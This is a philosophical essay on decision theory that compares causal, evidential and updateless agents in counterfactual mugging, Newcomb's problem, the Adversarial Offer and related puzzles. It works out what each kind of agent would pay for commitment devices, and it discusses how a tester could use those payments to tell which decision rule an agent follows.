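The usual argument for paying without a commitment appears in the comments on Nesov's post. If Omega told you instead that the coin had come up heads, and that it would have given you $10,000 if you were the sort of person who pays, you would wish you were. Since both outcomes were equally likely, you should want to be that sort of person, which means paying when Omega asks. Another commenter replied that the outcomes are no longer equally likely, because the coin has landed. This seems right. As with the hitchhiker, everyone can agree on what sort of agent to want to be and still disagree about what to do when Omega asks.

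A symmetrical version of the game gives some support to paying. However the coin lands, Omega asks for $100, then gives you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid had the coin landed the other way. Agents that always pay are certain to finish $9,900 ahead, while agents that consider only the side that came up compare losing $100 with losing nothing, refuse, and get nothing. So it can be a mistake to ignore what you would have done on the other side. But an agent that expects to make the same choice on both sides can pay here because it actually gains, and still consistently refuse to pay in Nesov's version.

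Meacham considers the objection that an agent should do what seems reasonable by its current beliefs, not its initial ones. He replies that if "reasonable" means maximising expected utility by current beliefs, the objection assumes what it needs to prove. His positive argument for cohesive decision theory is that it gives intuitively correct verdicts. That is plausible for Eve and her apple, but many people have the opposite intuition about Omega, so the argument can't do much to support the theory.

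Intuitions in favour of paying are also weaker evidence of choosing by policy than they seem, because other motives can explain them. One commenter retells the story with a neighbour, Bob, who spends $100 on your behalf on one of the last two tickets in a $10,000 lottery and picks the wrong one. Most of those who answered would pay Bob back, but you have to go on living next to Bob and want him to do you similar favours. LessWrong's page on the problem mentions Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that most people say yes if Omega often makes such requests. Repetition gives even a CDT agent a reputation to protect, as it does for a hitchhiker who expects to break down again. An agent may also pay because the act stands for the kind of person it wants to be, a motive suggested by Robert Nozick's idea of symbolic utility, which the Stanford Encyclopedia also discusses.

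Refusal looks much better when the stakes are higher. In Schmied's version of a case by the philosopher William MacAskill, you must take one of two transparent boxes. The right-hand box will cover your living room in glitter. The left-hand box contains a live bomb, which Omega put there only because it predicted that you would take the right-hand box if you saw a bomb. Omega errs once in a trillion trillion times. Judged in advance, taking the left-hand box is the better policy, because the box will almost always be empty and you will have nothing to clean up. An updateless agent that sees the bomb therefore takes that box and burns to death. If cleaning up is as bad as losing $200, a sophisticated updateful agent would pay almost $200 beforehand to be locked into the same choice, and would then pay everything it owned to be released once it saw the bomb. Defenders of updateless choice can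 correctly point out that this situation almost never arises, but that will reassure only someone who already accepts that the prior should decide.

*Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* grants that updateless choice is exactly right for an agent that only wants to maximise expected value by its prior, but argues that updateless agents would probably do worse on average in complex environments, because of "trapped priors" and poorer coordination. An agent that started out convinced that No-mega was common would keep refusing Omega, however many Omegas it met, if its policy still gave No-mega's branches their original weight.

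### Partly updateless agents

An agent may be partly updateless. Suppose that after seeing tails, it gives the heads branch a fraction w of the weight it gives the tails branch, where w is 1 for a fully updateless agent and 0 for an updateful one. If the prize on heads is G, the agent pays the $100 when w × G exceeds $100.

In Nesov's version, an agent pays if the weight w it gives the other branch is above 0.01, so an agent that has almost stopped caring about that branch still looks updateless. If the prize is cut from $10,000 to $101, only agents with w above about 0.99 pay. A fully updateless agent (w = 1) still pays, because the policy is worth 0.5 × $101 − 0.5 × $100 = $0.50. An agent with w = 0.5 refuses, because it values the prize at 0.5 × $101 = $50.50, which is less than the $100 it would have to pay.

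The most such an agent would pay for a commitment contract rises with the prize, then drops to zero. Before the toss it has ruled out neither branch, so it gives both full weight. With w = 0.5, it foresees that it will refuse to pay Omega whenever the prize is below $200. It would therefore pay up to $0.50 for a contract when the prize is $101, and nearly $50 when the prize is just under $200. Once the prize exceeds $200, it expects to pay Omega without a contract, so it would pay nothing for one. An updateful agent's maximum fee keeps rising with the prize, at half of G − $100. A tester could therefore estimate w by varying the prize and finding where the maximum fee drops to zero. A tester who offered only a $10,000 prize would mistake an agent with w = 0.02 for a fully updateless one.

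The weight may also depend on who would have received the prize. Once it learns how the coin landed, an agent could stop caring about its own income in the outcome that didn't happen but still care about other people in that outcome. It would then refuse to pay Nesov's Omega but would hand over $100 if the $10,000 would have gone to famine relief.

Agents can also differ in how much their prior already contains. Meacham lists several candidates for an agent's "initial" beliefs: the first ones it ever had, the ones it ought to have with no evidence, or those of an ideal subject in its situation. The choice affects what the agent pays. Suppose Omega says that it would have given you $10,000 if the first digit of π had been even. An agent whose prior includes elementary arithmetic gives that branch no weight and keeps its $100, though it may pay every time Omega uses a coin instead. Similarly,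 a designer who already knows that a particular coin came up tails has no reason to build an agent that pays on that coin. If the agent's prior includes the result, it will refuse to pay even though it follows an updateless rule exactly.

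## Newcomb's problem and the moment at which the device is offered

What an agent knows when it makes its plan also matters in Newcomb's problem, the oldest of these prediction puzzles, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. A small box holds $1,000, and a large box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the large box alone or both boxes. A predictor has already scanned the agent and put the million in the large box only if she forecast that the agent would take it alone. Suppose she is right 99% of the time, both about agents that take one box and about agents that take two.

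In the standard version, the large box is opaque. A CDT agent reasons that its choice can't change what is inside, so taking both boxes leaves it $1,000 richer either way. An EDT agent treats its choice as evidence of the forecast. It values taking only the large box at 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 and taking both at 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000, so it takes only the large box. An updateless agent gets the same figures when it compares policies and makes the same choice. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, point out that cohesive and functional decision theory agree with EDT here, so an agent's choice of boxes doesn't show whether it follows EDT or one of its updateless rivals.

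The transparent version of Newcomb's problem, which comes from Allan Gibbard and William Harper, separates updateless agents from both CDT and EDT agents. The agent sees into both boxes before it chooses. Whatever it sees, taking both is worth $1,000 more, and its choice is no longer evidence of anything it doesn't already know. CDT and EDT agents therefore both take two boxes, and the predictor nearly always leaves their large box empty. An updateless agent takes only the large box whatever it sees, so it gets nothing the one time in a hundred that the box is empty.

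Meacham excludes agents that would make any forecast about them false, such as one that takes both boxes when the large one is full and only the large one when it is empty. An agent that takes only the large box if it sees the million, and both boxes otherwise, would confirm either forecast. For such an agent, he assumes that the predictor is stingy and leaves the large box empty. The best policy is then to take only the large box, whether or not it is full.

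### Three times to buy a lock

Suppose a locksmith sells a lock that will keep the small box shut, so that the buyer can take only the large one. The buyer pays the fee whatever the boxes contain. The predictor is also 99% accurate about agents with locks, including those that buy one after she has scanned them.

A CDT agent offered the lock before the scan knows that it would otherwise take both boxes. The lock raises its expected payoff from $11,000 to $990,000, so it would pay up to $979,000 for it. After the scan, the lock can't bring it the million and would make it give up the $1,000 in the small box, so the agent would demand $1,000 to accept it.

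An EDT agent doesn't need the lock when the large box is opaque, because it will leave the small box anyway. When the boxes are transparent, it foresees that it will take both once it has looked, so it would pay up to $979,000 for the lock before the scan. It would pay just as much after the scan if it hasn't yet looked, because buying the lock is evidence that the predictor foresaw the purchase. Once it has seen the contents, it would pay nothing, because the lock would only make it give up the $1,000 in the small box.

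| Agent and version | Before the scan | After the scan, before looking | After looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT, opaque | $979,000 | $0 | — |
| CDT, transparent | $979,000 | $0 | $0 |
| EDT, opaque | $0 | $0 | — |
| EDT, transparent | $979,000 | $979,000 | $0 |
| Updateless, either version | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The positive figures are for sophisticated agents, since naive ones again offer nothing.

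If the predictor is right with probability q, the large sum is V and the small sum is c, the fee is (2q − 1)V − c. When V is 1,000 times c, the fee is positive as long as she is right more than 50.05% of the time. But her accuracy alone doesn't give a CDT agent a reason to pay, because she might base her predictions on the agent's age, sex and education, none of which a lock changes.

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, treats this as the crux of the problem. He imagines a policy-maker who could get everyone to follow CDT or everyone to follow EDT. EDT gives better results only if switching to it lowers the probability of a two-box forecast by more than the ratio of the small sum to the large one, which is 0.001 here. By the same arithmetic, if buying the lock causes the probability of the million to rise by Δ, a CDT agent will pay up to Δ × $1,000,000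 − $1,000 for it. If the predictor can read the lock itself, Δ is 0.98 and the agent will pay up to the familiar $979,000. If the predictor relies mostly on the agent's schooling, Δ might be 0.1 and the maximum fee $99,000. After the scan, Δ is zero, so the agent will pay nothing.

### When the demand stops

If a locksmith offers the device before the scan and the boxes are transparent, CDT and EDT agents will offer to pay him the same amount. The payment shows that the buyer expects to take both boxes without the device, but it doesn't show why, and the two agents have different reasons.

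The CDT agent stops wanting the lock when the scan ends, though it has learned nothing from the scan. With an opaque box, it makes no relevant observation between buying the lock and choosing, and it would still have paid $979,000, so its payment can't be evidence that it conditions on what it observes. It pays because it ranks acts by what they cause, and after the scan its choice can no longer affect whether the million is there. The EDT agent does change its mind because of an observation, since it wants the lock until it looks in the box.

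Offering a blindfold would distinguish an EDT agent from CDT and updateless agents. The blindfold turns the transparent version of Newcomb's problem into the opaque one, in which an EDT agent takes one box, so an EDT agent that has not yet looked would pay up to $979,000 for it. A CDT agent takes both boxes with or without the blindfold, so it would pay nothing for it at any time. An updateless agent would also pay nothing.

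The timing of demand also helps rule out an ordinary fear of temptation as the reason for buying the lock. Suppose an updateless agent thinks there is a 30% chance that it will give in and take both boxes, and the predictor foresees such lapses as well as she foresees everything else. Its expected payoff without the lock is 0.7 × $990,000 + 0.3 × $11,000 = $696,300, compared with $990,000 with it, so it would pay up to $293,700. But it would pay this at any of the three times, because it could lapse at any point until it has chosen. Fear of temptation therefore does not easily explain demand that drops to zero when the scan ends.

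A tester could therefore always sell the lock on a Tuesday and change only the day of the scan. An agent that pays for the lock when the scan is on Wednesday, but refuses when it was on Monday, is very probably following CDT, provided that it believes what the tester tells it about the dates and believes that it is not itself a simulation. *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* raises the possibility that the predictor works by simulating the agent, in which case the agent may be the simulation. A CDT agent that cares about its real counterpart's money will take one box, and need no lock, once it thinks the chance of being the simulation is above 1 in 1,001.

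### Locks for problems nobody has announced

All this assumes that the agent hears about the game before the prediction is made. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, says it is uncontroversial that such an agent should commit to taking one box if it can. He adds that, once committed, the agent carries out a plan, much as an automaton would, rather than deciding to take one box. If he is right, a tester learns about a buyer's decision rule from the purchase, and nothing more from watching the buyer take only one box.

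In the standard story, though, the agent learns of the predictor only after the predictor has filled the boxes. A commitment device for that case would have to be general, and she would have to buy it before knowing what problems are coming. Some philosophers think we should all want to be one-boxers in this way. Schwarz replies with a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge. A demon has predicted what you would do in Newcomb's problem, and has put $1 million in the opaque box only if it predicted that you would take both boxes. Everyone takes both boxes in the demon's case, but those who would have taken one in the original problem usually find only $1,000.

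If the demon is also 99% accurate, a general one-boxing disposition costs its owner 0.98 × $1,000,000 = $980,000 when they meet her. Let r be the chance of meeting the demon rather than Newcomb's predictor. A CDT agent's maximum fee for the general lock is then

(1 − r) × $979,000 − r × $980,000 = $979,000 − $1,959,000r.

With a 10% chance of the demon, this is $783,100. It reaches zero when r is just under one half, and above that an updateless agent would also take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Schwarz sees no reason to think the demon more far-fetched than the predictor. One of his commenters disagreed, arguing that people constantly judge each other's character to decide whether to trust each other, while revengeful demons are rare. That seems right about everyday life, and it would keep r low. Schwarz replied that real people also care about integrity, reputation and the person they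 are dealing with, so fewer of these everyday cases may be Newcomb problems than it appears.

### The Yankees and the Red Sox

In the opaque problem, EDT agents usually end up much richer than CDT agents, and both can foresee this. Gibbard and Harper put the resulting challenge to CDT as "if you're so smart, why ain't you rich?" The usual reply is that the predictor rewards irrationality. Wells defends CDT in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* by separating how well an agent does because of its opportunities from how well it does because of its decisions. On this view, the CDT agent ends up poorer because it had a worse pair of boxes to choose from.

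Arntzenius (2008), in *No Regrets*, tries a more aggressive reply with a case in which EDT agents predictably end up poorer than CDT agents. Mary bets on a series of baseball games between the Yankees and the Red Sox, and she is sure the Yankees win 90% of them. On each game she must bet on one team or the other. A Yankees bet wins $1 or loses $2, and a Red Sox bet wins $2 or loses $1. On average a Yankees bet is worth 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = $0.70, and a Red Sox bet is worth −$0.70.

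Just before each bet, a perfect predictor tells Mary whether she will win or lose it. A Red Sox bet pays $2 if it wins and costs $1 if it loses, while a Yankees bet pays $1 if it wins and costs $2 if it loses. Whichever announcement she hears, the Red Sox bet looks $1 better to her as an EDT agent. She therefore bets on the Red Sox in every game, and over the ten-game series that Meacham uses she expects to lose $7. A CDT agent ignores the announcements because they have no bearing on what its bet can cause. It bets on the Yankees in every game and expects to win $7.

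Mary can foresee this before the series starts. A contract that held her to betting on the Yankees would raise her expected return from −$7 to +$7, so she would pay up to $14 for it. She would pay just as much for earplugs. The CDT agent would pay nothing for either, and neither would an updateless agent, since always betting on the Yankees is the better policy from the start.

The order of CDT and EDT is therefore the reverse of their order in the opaque Newcomb problem, where only the CDT agent would pay. A tester who used demand for commitment as a general measure of how far an agent is from updateless choice would get opposite rankings of the two agents from the Newcomb and baseball problems.

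Mary's demand for commitment also reverses once she hears the predictor's announcement. If she were under contract to back the Yankees, she would pay up to $1 per game to be released, whichever announcement she had heard. A seller could charge her nearly $14 for the contract and then unexpectedly offer to release her for nearly $1 per game. She would end up backing the Red Sox, with an expected total loss of almost $31. If she foresaw the release offers, she wouldn't buy the contract.

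Arntzenius compares this sort of reversal to a customer who pays 10 cents today to change Thursday's order from orange juice to coffee, knowing that tomorrow they will want to pay 10 cents to change it back. He concedes that a customer with foresight can decline the first change, but he still finds the foreseeable reversal worrying. His principle is that what you now expect to want after merely learning something should match what you want now. You would take the advice of a friend who shared your aims and knew more than you did, and your later self also shares your aims and knows more. EDT violates this principle in both the transparent-box and baseball cases. CDT satisfies it, at least when the agent divides up the possible situations finely enough. This fits the table of fees, in which looking into the boxes never changes what a CDT agent will pay.

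Ahmed and Price (2012), in *Arntzenius on ‘Why ain’cha rich?’*, argue that the example is subtly incoherent. Arntzenius himself has to assume that the CDT bettor has no opinion about which bet he will place. Otherwise, a bettor who knew that he always backed the Yankees, and heard that he was about to lose, could infer that the Red Sox would win and would want to switch. His zero fee for the contract is therefore less secure than Mary's $14.

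### Whether the lack of a lock excuses the rule

Mary might say that nothing is wrong with EDT and that she was only unlucky to have no contract to sign. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, argue similarly about puzzles with infinitely many choices, such as Eve's apple. In their view, being unable to bind oneself is not a defect of rationality, and rational agents who can't do it are open to exploitation in some situations. Meacham develops this idea into what he calls the Binding Principle, which says that if a decision theory has a counterintuitive result only for agents that cannot bind themselves, the result doesn't count against the theory. He limits the principle to rules that depend only on the agent's beliefs, utilities and available acts. Otherwise it would excuse a rule on which people should maximise utility when they can bind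 themselves and minimise it when they can't.

In the argument about riches, Arntzenius's principle would excuse EDT's bad results with transparent boxes and with baseball, because EDT agents do badly there only when they have had no chance to buy a lock or a contract. It would therefore undermine his own baseball example. The principle does not excuse CDT if the predictor made her forecast before the agent was born. No lock the agent can buy will then influence the forecast, so a CDT agent refuses every offer and still takes both boxes. An updateless agent would refuse every offer too, so a tester would have to watch the agent choose to tell which kind it is.

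It would also settle a question that Brian Skyrms raised in 1982, about whether a decision rule recommends itself. A rule is self-recommending, from an agent's point of view, if it ranks the strategy its followers actually carry out highest among all the strategies that agent could follow for every decision it might face. EDT fails this test with the transparent boxes, where it ranks always taking one box far above what EDT agents do. CDT fails with Eve's apple, where it ranks stopping after a hundred pieces above what Eve does when she follows CDT.

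This is the same quantity as the maximum fee. A rule recommends itself when V(best), the value of the top-ranked strategy, equals V(expected), and an agent who follows such a rule would pay nothing for a perfect device. Meacham excludes three kinds of agent before applying the test: those who expect to update badly, for instance by forgetting how a coin landed, those who expect their utilities to change, and those who expect to stray from the rule. A tester has to exclude much the same agents before treating a payment as evidence of a decision rule. Among the remaining agents, willingness to pay a positive fee shows that the buyer's current rule ranks following a different rule higher.

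If we accept the Binding Principle, the admission is harmless, because an agent that can bind itself will carry out the top-ranked strategy. Meacham thinks we should reject the principle. An agent offered a binding device has more acts available and so faces a different decision problem, and doing well in that problem doesn't answer the objection that it does badly in the original one. He compares this to a reply some causal theorists give to Death in Damascus. A man must spend tomorrow in Damascus or Aleppo, and Death, who predicts people very well, already has an appointment with him in one of them. Under CDT, any reason to think he will go to one city is a reason to prefer the other. The theorists reply that the problem disappears if he can toss a coin that Death can't predict, but the coin changes his situation by raising his chance of surviving from almost none to 50%. Omniscience would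 help him too, and nobody thinks that excuses a decision rule that gives ordinary people bad results.

Meacham does allow a weaker principle, on which a rule isn't at fault for a bad result that no rule could avoid without binding. But cohesive decision theory recommends taking one box in the transparent version and permits Eve to stop in time, both without binding, so the weaker principle doesn't defend CDT or EDT.

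I find it hard to fault the point that the two problems are different, though it is compatible with Schwarz's view. He has some sympathy with the idea that an ideally rational agent would be able to bind itself, just as he thinks it would be able to randomise.

 

A CDT agent may want a commitment device even after the prediction has been made. Reed Richter imagined the doomed man in the desert halfway between the two cities, an hour's walk from each, with five hours until nightfall, when jackals will eat anyone still outside. Each time he starts towards one city, he comes to expect Death there and turns round, so he wastes four hours before he has to hurry to the nearer city. He would pay to have someone march him straight to either city, even though Death wrote down the appointment weeks ago. The zeros in the CDT rows of the table therefore apply to Newcomb's problem, where one act is better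 whatever the prediction, but not to every problem with a predictor.

### The causalist's defence and the peppermint

A causal decision theorist can accept every figure in the table and still hold that the agent's change of mind is justified. As Oesterheld and Conitzer present the defence, committing to one box before the scan causes the million to be in the large box, but nothing the agent does after the scan affects the contents. An agent that cares about what its acts cause ought therefore to treat the two moments differently.

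Oesterheld and Conitzer add that it would be hypocritical for EDT's supporters to object, since an EDT agent does the same with transparent boxes when it looks inside. At that moment it loses evidential control, meaning that its choice stops being evidence about the contents. Each agent can point to the event that changed its mind. (They think this defence fails for their own Adversarial Offer with Opt-Out, a two-step problem in which a CDT agent changes its mind with no such event between the steps.) The defence works against the charge of inconsistency, but the agent still has a reason to wish, before the scan, that it would act differently afterwards, and it would pay the locksmith because of that wish.

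A causal decision theorist who would rather not pay for a commitment device could adopt what Oesterheld and Conitzer call policy-CDT. On one reading, the agent follows whatever policy CDT would have liked to commit to at some time before the first decision in the scenario. It then doesn't need the device, because it already acts as the device would have made it act. But the rule has to specify that time, and Oesterheld and Conitzer's peppermint example shows how much depends on which time is chosen.

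On Thursday, the agent decides whether to eat a peppermint. On Friday, the predictor scans the agent, and on Saturday the agent faces the two boxes. The prediction is based only on Friday's scan, and the agent need not have expected a predictor on Thursday. Because the agent's first decision was on Thursday, policy-CDT evaluates Saturday's choice from a time before the scan, when committing to one box would still have caused the million to be there, so the agent takes one box. Without the decision about the peppermint, the agent's first decision comes on Saturday, after the scan, and it takes both boxes.

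A causal theorist will find it hard to accept that a sweet could be worth so much. Oesterheld and Conitzer connect the result to McClennen's condition of separability, which requires that the right choice in a situation not depend on what other decisions the agent has faced or might have faced. Policy-CDT violates this condition. One could stipulate the starting date, such as the agent's birth or the time of its first beliefs, but the agent would then take both boxes if the predictor made her forecast before that date. An updateless agent avoids this difficulty if it counts the correlation between its policy and the forecast, as EDT would, and its prior doesn't already include what is in the boxes.

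The locksmith also has a problem with policy-CDT, because his offer can change what the agent does. If he offers the lock on Thursday, the agent has a decision to make before the scan, just as it does with the peppermint. It turns down the lock and takes one box on Saturday. If he makes no offer and there is no peppermint, the agent takes both boxes.

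## Paying to avoid a choice in the Adversarial Offer

In Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent no longer wants a commitment device once the predictor has scanned the agent. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's Adversarial Offer, a CDT agent pays for one even after the predictor has made her prediction, and it does so to avoid an offer it would be free to decline.

### Two boxes at a dollar each

A seller offers two closed boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may take one of them or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted what he would do and put $3 in each box she expected him not to buy, so both boxes contain $3 if she predicted he would buy neither. Her predictions are right 75% of the time, and the buyer and seller both know this.

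Whichever box he buys has a 25% chance of containing the money, so it is worth 0.25 × $3 = $0.75, and he loses an average of $0.25 of the $1 he paid. An EDT agent makes this calculation because it treats its own purchase as evidence of the forecast, so it does not buy. An updateless agent that takes into account the correlation between its policy and the forecast does not buy either.

A CDT buyer uses the probabilities he had before taking his own choice into account. Let p₁ and p₂ be his probabilities that she predicted he would buy box 1 or box 2, and p₀ his probability that she predicted no purchase. Box 1 contains money unless she predicted that he would buy it, so the chance of money there is p₀ + p₂. For box 2 it is p₀ + p₁. Since the three probabilities add up to 1, the two chances add up to

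(p₀ + p₂) + (p₀ + p₁) = 1 + p₀,

which is at least 1. They can't both be below one half. At least one of the boxes is therefore worth ½ × $3 − $1 = $0.50 or more to him, and he buys it.

Once the buyer has paid, he agrees with the seller that his box is 75% likely to be empty, because he now knows which one he chose. He could foresee that he would regret the purchase, but this gave him no reason to act differently.

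Oesterheld and Conitzer then add an earlier decision. The seller makes her forecast on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel the sale for $0.20, without having tried to forecast whether the buyer will accept. On Monday, he thinks about Tuesday's purchase as an onlooker would. He will buy one of the boxes, though he may not know which, and it has a 75% chance of being empty. He expects to lose $0.25 if he goes ahead and only $0.20 if he cancels, so he pays. He could have kept all his money by refusing both offers.

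The buyer would pay at most $0.25 to cancel the offer, but he would pay more for a device that commits him to a box. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that he can't commit himself on Monday to what he will do on Tuesday. Suppose a notary offers to bind him on Monday to buying whichever box he names. He would be choosing the box then, so he would value naming it as he would value buying it on Tuesday, at $0.50 or more. His maximum fee is therefore at least $0.50 − (−$0.25) = $0.75. If the seller forecasts bound buyers just as accurately, he will lose an average of $0.25 on the box as well as the fee, whereas the lock in Newcomb's problem made its buyer richer.

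### What the twenty cents reveals

The buyer pays on Monday because of what he expects to do on Tuesday, and he need not be using CDT when he pays. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that someone who follows EDT on Monday, but knows he will follow CDT on Tuesday, also pays the $0.20. An updateless agent with the same expectation about Tuesday would pay too. They also imagine the seller making Monday's offer to the buyer's wife, who shares his bank account and his beliefs. She pays to keep him away from the boxes. Whether he pays or she does, the payment is evidence of how the payer expects him to choose on Tuesday.

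This makes the offer a fairly good way to measure an agent's forecast of whether it will buy a box. If the agent thinks it will buy with probability r, going ahead is worth −$0.25r, so it will pay at most $0.25r to avoid the choice. It pays $0.20 only if it is more than 80% sure that it will buy. An agent whose maximum fee is $0.10 puts the chance at 40%.

The forecast may still be wrong. An agent that would in fact have declined both boxes may pay to cancel a harmless sale. A naive CDT agent that expects to decline them will refuse to pay on Monday and then buy a box on Tuesday. (Language models, whose forecasts can be incoherent, raise a further difficulty that comes up later.)

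The payment also doesn't show that the agent updates on evidence. The buyer learns nothing about the boxes between Monday and Tuesday, and the seller made her forecast before either day. The loss arises only because CDT treats predicting his purchase on Monday differently from deciding on it on Tuesday. Like CDT, EDT updates on evidence, but an EDT agent that expects to keep using EDT refuses both offers and loses nothing. A tester who used this money pump to detect updating would therefore group EDT agents with updateless ones.

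Policy-CDT also avoids paying on Monday, because among the policies it compares, buying nothing is certain to leave the agent $0.20 better off than opting out. When the sale is the only decision, however, the agent still buys a box and loses $0.25 on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer are also unsure what policy-CDT should recommend when the wife makes Monday's decision.

### A buyer who stays undecided

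Some causal decision theorists deny that CDT tells anyone to buy a box. The calculation above lets the buyer act on the probabilities he had before deliberating. Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, prefers a version of CDT on which an option must still look best at the moment of choosing it. None of the three options passes this test. If the buyer leans towards box 1, it is probably empty and box 2 is probably full. The reverse is true if he leans towards box 2. If he leans towards buying nothing, both boxes are probably full. He should therefore stay undecided, and something other than rational choice will determine what he does.

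Suppose the seller can predict that the buyer will be undecided but not which box he will choose. If the buyer is evenly torn between the two boxes, the one he chooses has at least an even chance of containing $3, so his expected profit is at least $0.50. He has no reason to pay on Monday, and he does better than the EDT agent, who gains nothing.

Oesterheld and Conitzer discuss a similar escape, in which the buyer tosses a coin that the seller can't predict. They reply that a CDT agent never strictly prefers tossing a coin, so one that breaks ties alphabetically can still be exploited. An extra cent in box 1 might also remove the tie. If the seller can see the toss and then empties both boxes, tossing the coin causes the buyer to lose the money, so a CDT buyer won't toss it and is back in the original problem. But if she only predicts the toss and leaves the boxes empty in advance, the scheme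 may fail, because a buyer who thinks she expects a toss will think that both boxes are empty and buy neither.

The seller doesn't have to predict very well. Suppose she is right only 55% of the time and puts $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. A CDT buyer still calculates that buying one of them will gain him at least ½ × $2.10 − $1 = $0.05 on average, but he actually loses an average of $1 − 0.45 × $2.10, or about 5.5 cents. Many people are at least this predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly won 61% more often than it lost, over about 2.2 million rounds. If the buyer is a deterministic program, a seller who has its source code can predict it perfectly.

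These replies don't fully answer Schwarz, because his buyer hasn't chosen to toss anything. But something still settles what the buyer does, and a good enough predictor might foresee that too. Schwarz accepts that in this case the buyer has no stable choice and no stable state of indecision. He thinks that buying nothing is intuitively better than buying a box. He adds that, on the view that rationality gives no guidance here, a buyer who expected to take a box anyway should pay the $0.20, and he isn't sure how bad that would be. That seems reasonable, and it again makes the payment depend on what the buyer expects himself to do.

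A refusal on Monday could therefore come from an EDT agent, an updateless agent or a CDT agent of Schwarz's kind. If the tester then offers the boxes many times, only the agent of Schwarz's kind will sometimes take one. Repeating the offer wouldn't identify another causalist whom Oesterheld and Conitzer describe, who uses several probability distributions and judges each option by the distribution under which it does worst. Each box is probably empty under one distribution or another, so this agent refuses both offers, but it still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

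### Betting on the predictor

CDT agents can also revise a plan without learning anything new. Schwarz's *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* illustrates this with Newcomb Insurance, a case from Arif Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. It begins as a small Newcomb problem. The transparent box is empty, and the opaque one contains $100 if the predictor forecast that the agent would take it alone. Before opening it, the agent must bet on whether the forecast was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. The agent is almost certain that the forecast was right.

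| Plan | She forecast one box | She forecast two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet that she was right | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet that she was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Two boxes, bet that she was right | $25 | $25 |
| Two boxes, bet that she was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

A sophisticated agent first works out how it will bet. Since the predictor is nearly always right, it will bet that she was right. Given that bet, under CDT it can take one box if it is confident that she forecast one, and both if it is confident that she forecast two. But whichever option it takes, and whatever she forecast, it would get $50 more by taking the other option and betting that she was wrong. If the agent compared whole plans, it would therefore want to bet that she was wrong, but when the time comes to bet, it bets that she was right.

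Ahmed uses this against the usual argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, that you shouldn't choose an act when you know a particular alternative would leave you better off. He argues that whatever supports this principle for single acts also supports it for sequences of acts, and CDT violates it for sequences. Schwarz replies that the principle concerns what an agent can control. Two prisoners who betray each other would both have done better by staying silent, but neither could bring that about alone. Similarly, an agent choosing boxes doesn't control its later bet. This reply explains why each choice can be sensible on its own. It is less satisfying as an account of one agent whose aims and information stay the same throughout, and Schwarz agrees that one would have expected such an agent's plans and acts to match.

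The version of CDT also determines whether the agent would pay to be bound. On the orthodox version, an agent confident that the predictor forecast that it would take one box expects $125 without a contract, but $175 if it takes both boxes and bets against her. It would therefore pay nearly $50 for a contract that binds it to do so. If the predictor foresees what signers do, the agent will probably lose $25 on top of the fee.

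Schwarz's preferred version, in *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, gives a different answer. The agent can also toss a fair coin to decide how many boxes to take, and the predictor can foresee the decision to toss but not the result. The only whole plan the agent can settle on is to toss the coin and bet that the predictor was wrong, which is worth $75 because the opaque box is full only half the time. If it decides one step at a time, it can settle on one box, bet that she was right and collect $125. Schwarz concludes that the agent shouldn't bind itself even if it can. The agent foreseeably departs from the plan it would have chosen but has no use for a commitment device, so an agent that revises its plan isn't always willing to pay for one.

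### Sixty dollars to swap boxes

The losses are harder to excuse in Gallow (2022), *Escaping the Cycle*, where a CDT agent pays to change a choice it has just made. A predictor has forecast which of three boxes, A, B or C, the agent will end up with. She is right 80% of the time and names each of the other two boxes 10% of the time. The amount in each box depends on her forecast, and a negative amount is money the agent must pay.

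| Final box | She forecast A | She forecast B | She forecast C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0 | −$100 | $100 |
| B | $100 | $0 | −$100 |
| C | −$100 | $100 | $0 |

The agent names a box, and an assistant offers to exchange it for the next one, A for B, B for C or C for A, at a price of $60. Suppose the agent has named A and thinks it will keep it with probability a. The probability that she forecast A is then 0.1 + 0.7a, the probability that she forecast B is 0.8 − 0.7a, and the probability that she forecast C is 0.1. By CDT's reckoning,

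value of keeping A = −$100(0.8 − 0.7a) + $100(0.1) = $70a − $70,

value of swapping for B = $100(0.1 + 0.7a) − $100(0.1) − $60 = $70a − $60.

Swapping is worth $10 more whatever a is, so the agent pays. The predictor's two kinds of mistake cancel out, so on average the box the agent ends up with is worth nothing and the agent loses $60. It could have had box B for free by naming it at the start. Knowing about the assistant's offer in advance doesn't help, because the agent will want to swap whichever box it names.

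The agent would even pay $60 to change the order in which it sees the boxes. If it is offered A first and can choose between B and C after declining, it takes A. If it is offered B first and can choose between A and C after declining, it takes B. It values B at $70 more than A in a direct choice, so it pays for the second order. An observer might easily mistake this for a demand for commitment, since the agent is paying to control its later options.

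Gallow accepts that CDT has these consequences and defends it anyway. He grants that the agent can't blame its losses on worse opportunities, as causalists do in Newcomb's problem, because someone indifferent between the boxes would break even in the same environment. He describes the loss as a tragedy of the commons within one person, whose earlier and later selves each choose rationally but can't coordinate. He adds that EDT agents lose money in other sequences. In an example from Wells, an EDT agent choosing a box for an orphan called Oliver would take $60 from him to stop him revealing what is inside, because knowing would change the agent's choice. That payment depends on information, whereas the CDT agent pays its $60 without receiving any.

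Schwarz agrees that the agent should swap but rejects Gallow's explanation. He argues that people who all care only about the same total can't create a tragedy of the commons, and that at both stages this agent cares only about its total payoff. He thinks the case is closer to Newcomb's problem. With a perfect predictor, a CDT agent that names A and then swaps will find that A contained $100 and B contains nothing, while an EDT agent that names A and keeps it will find nothing in A and have turned down $100 in B.

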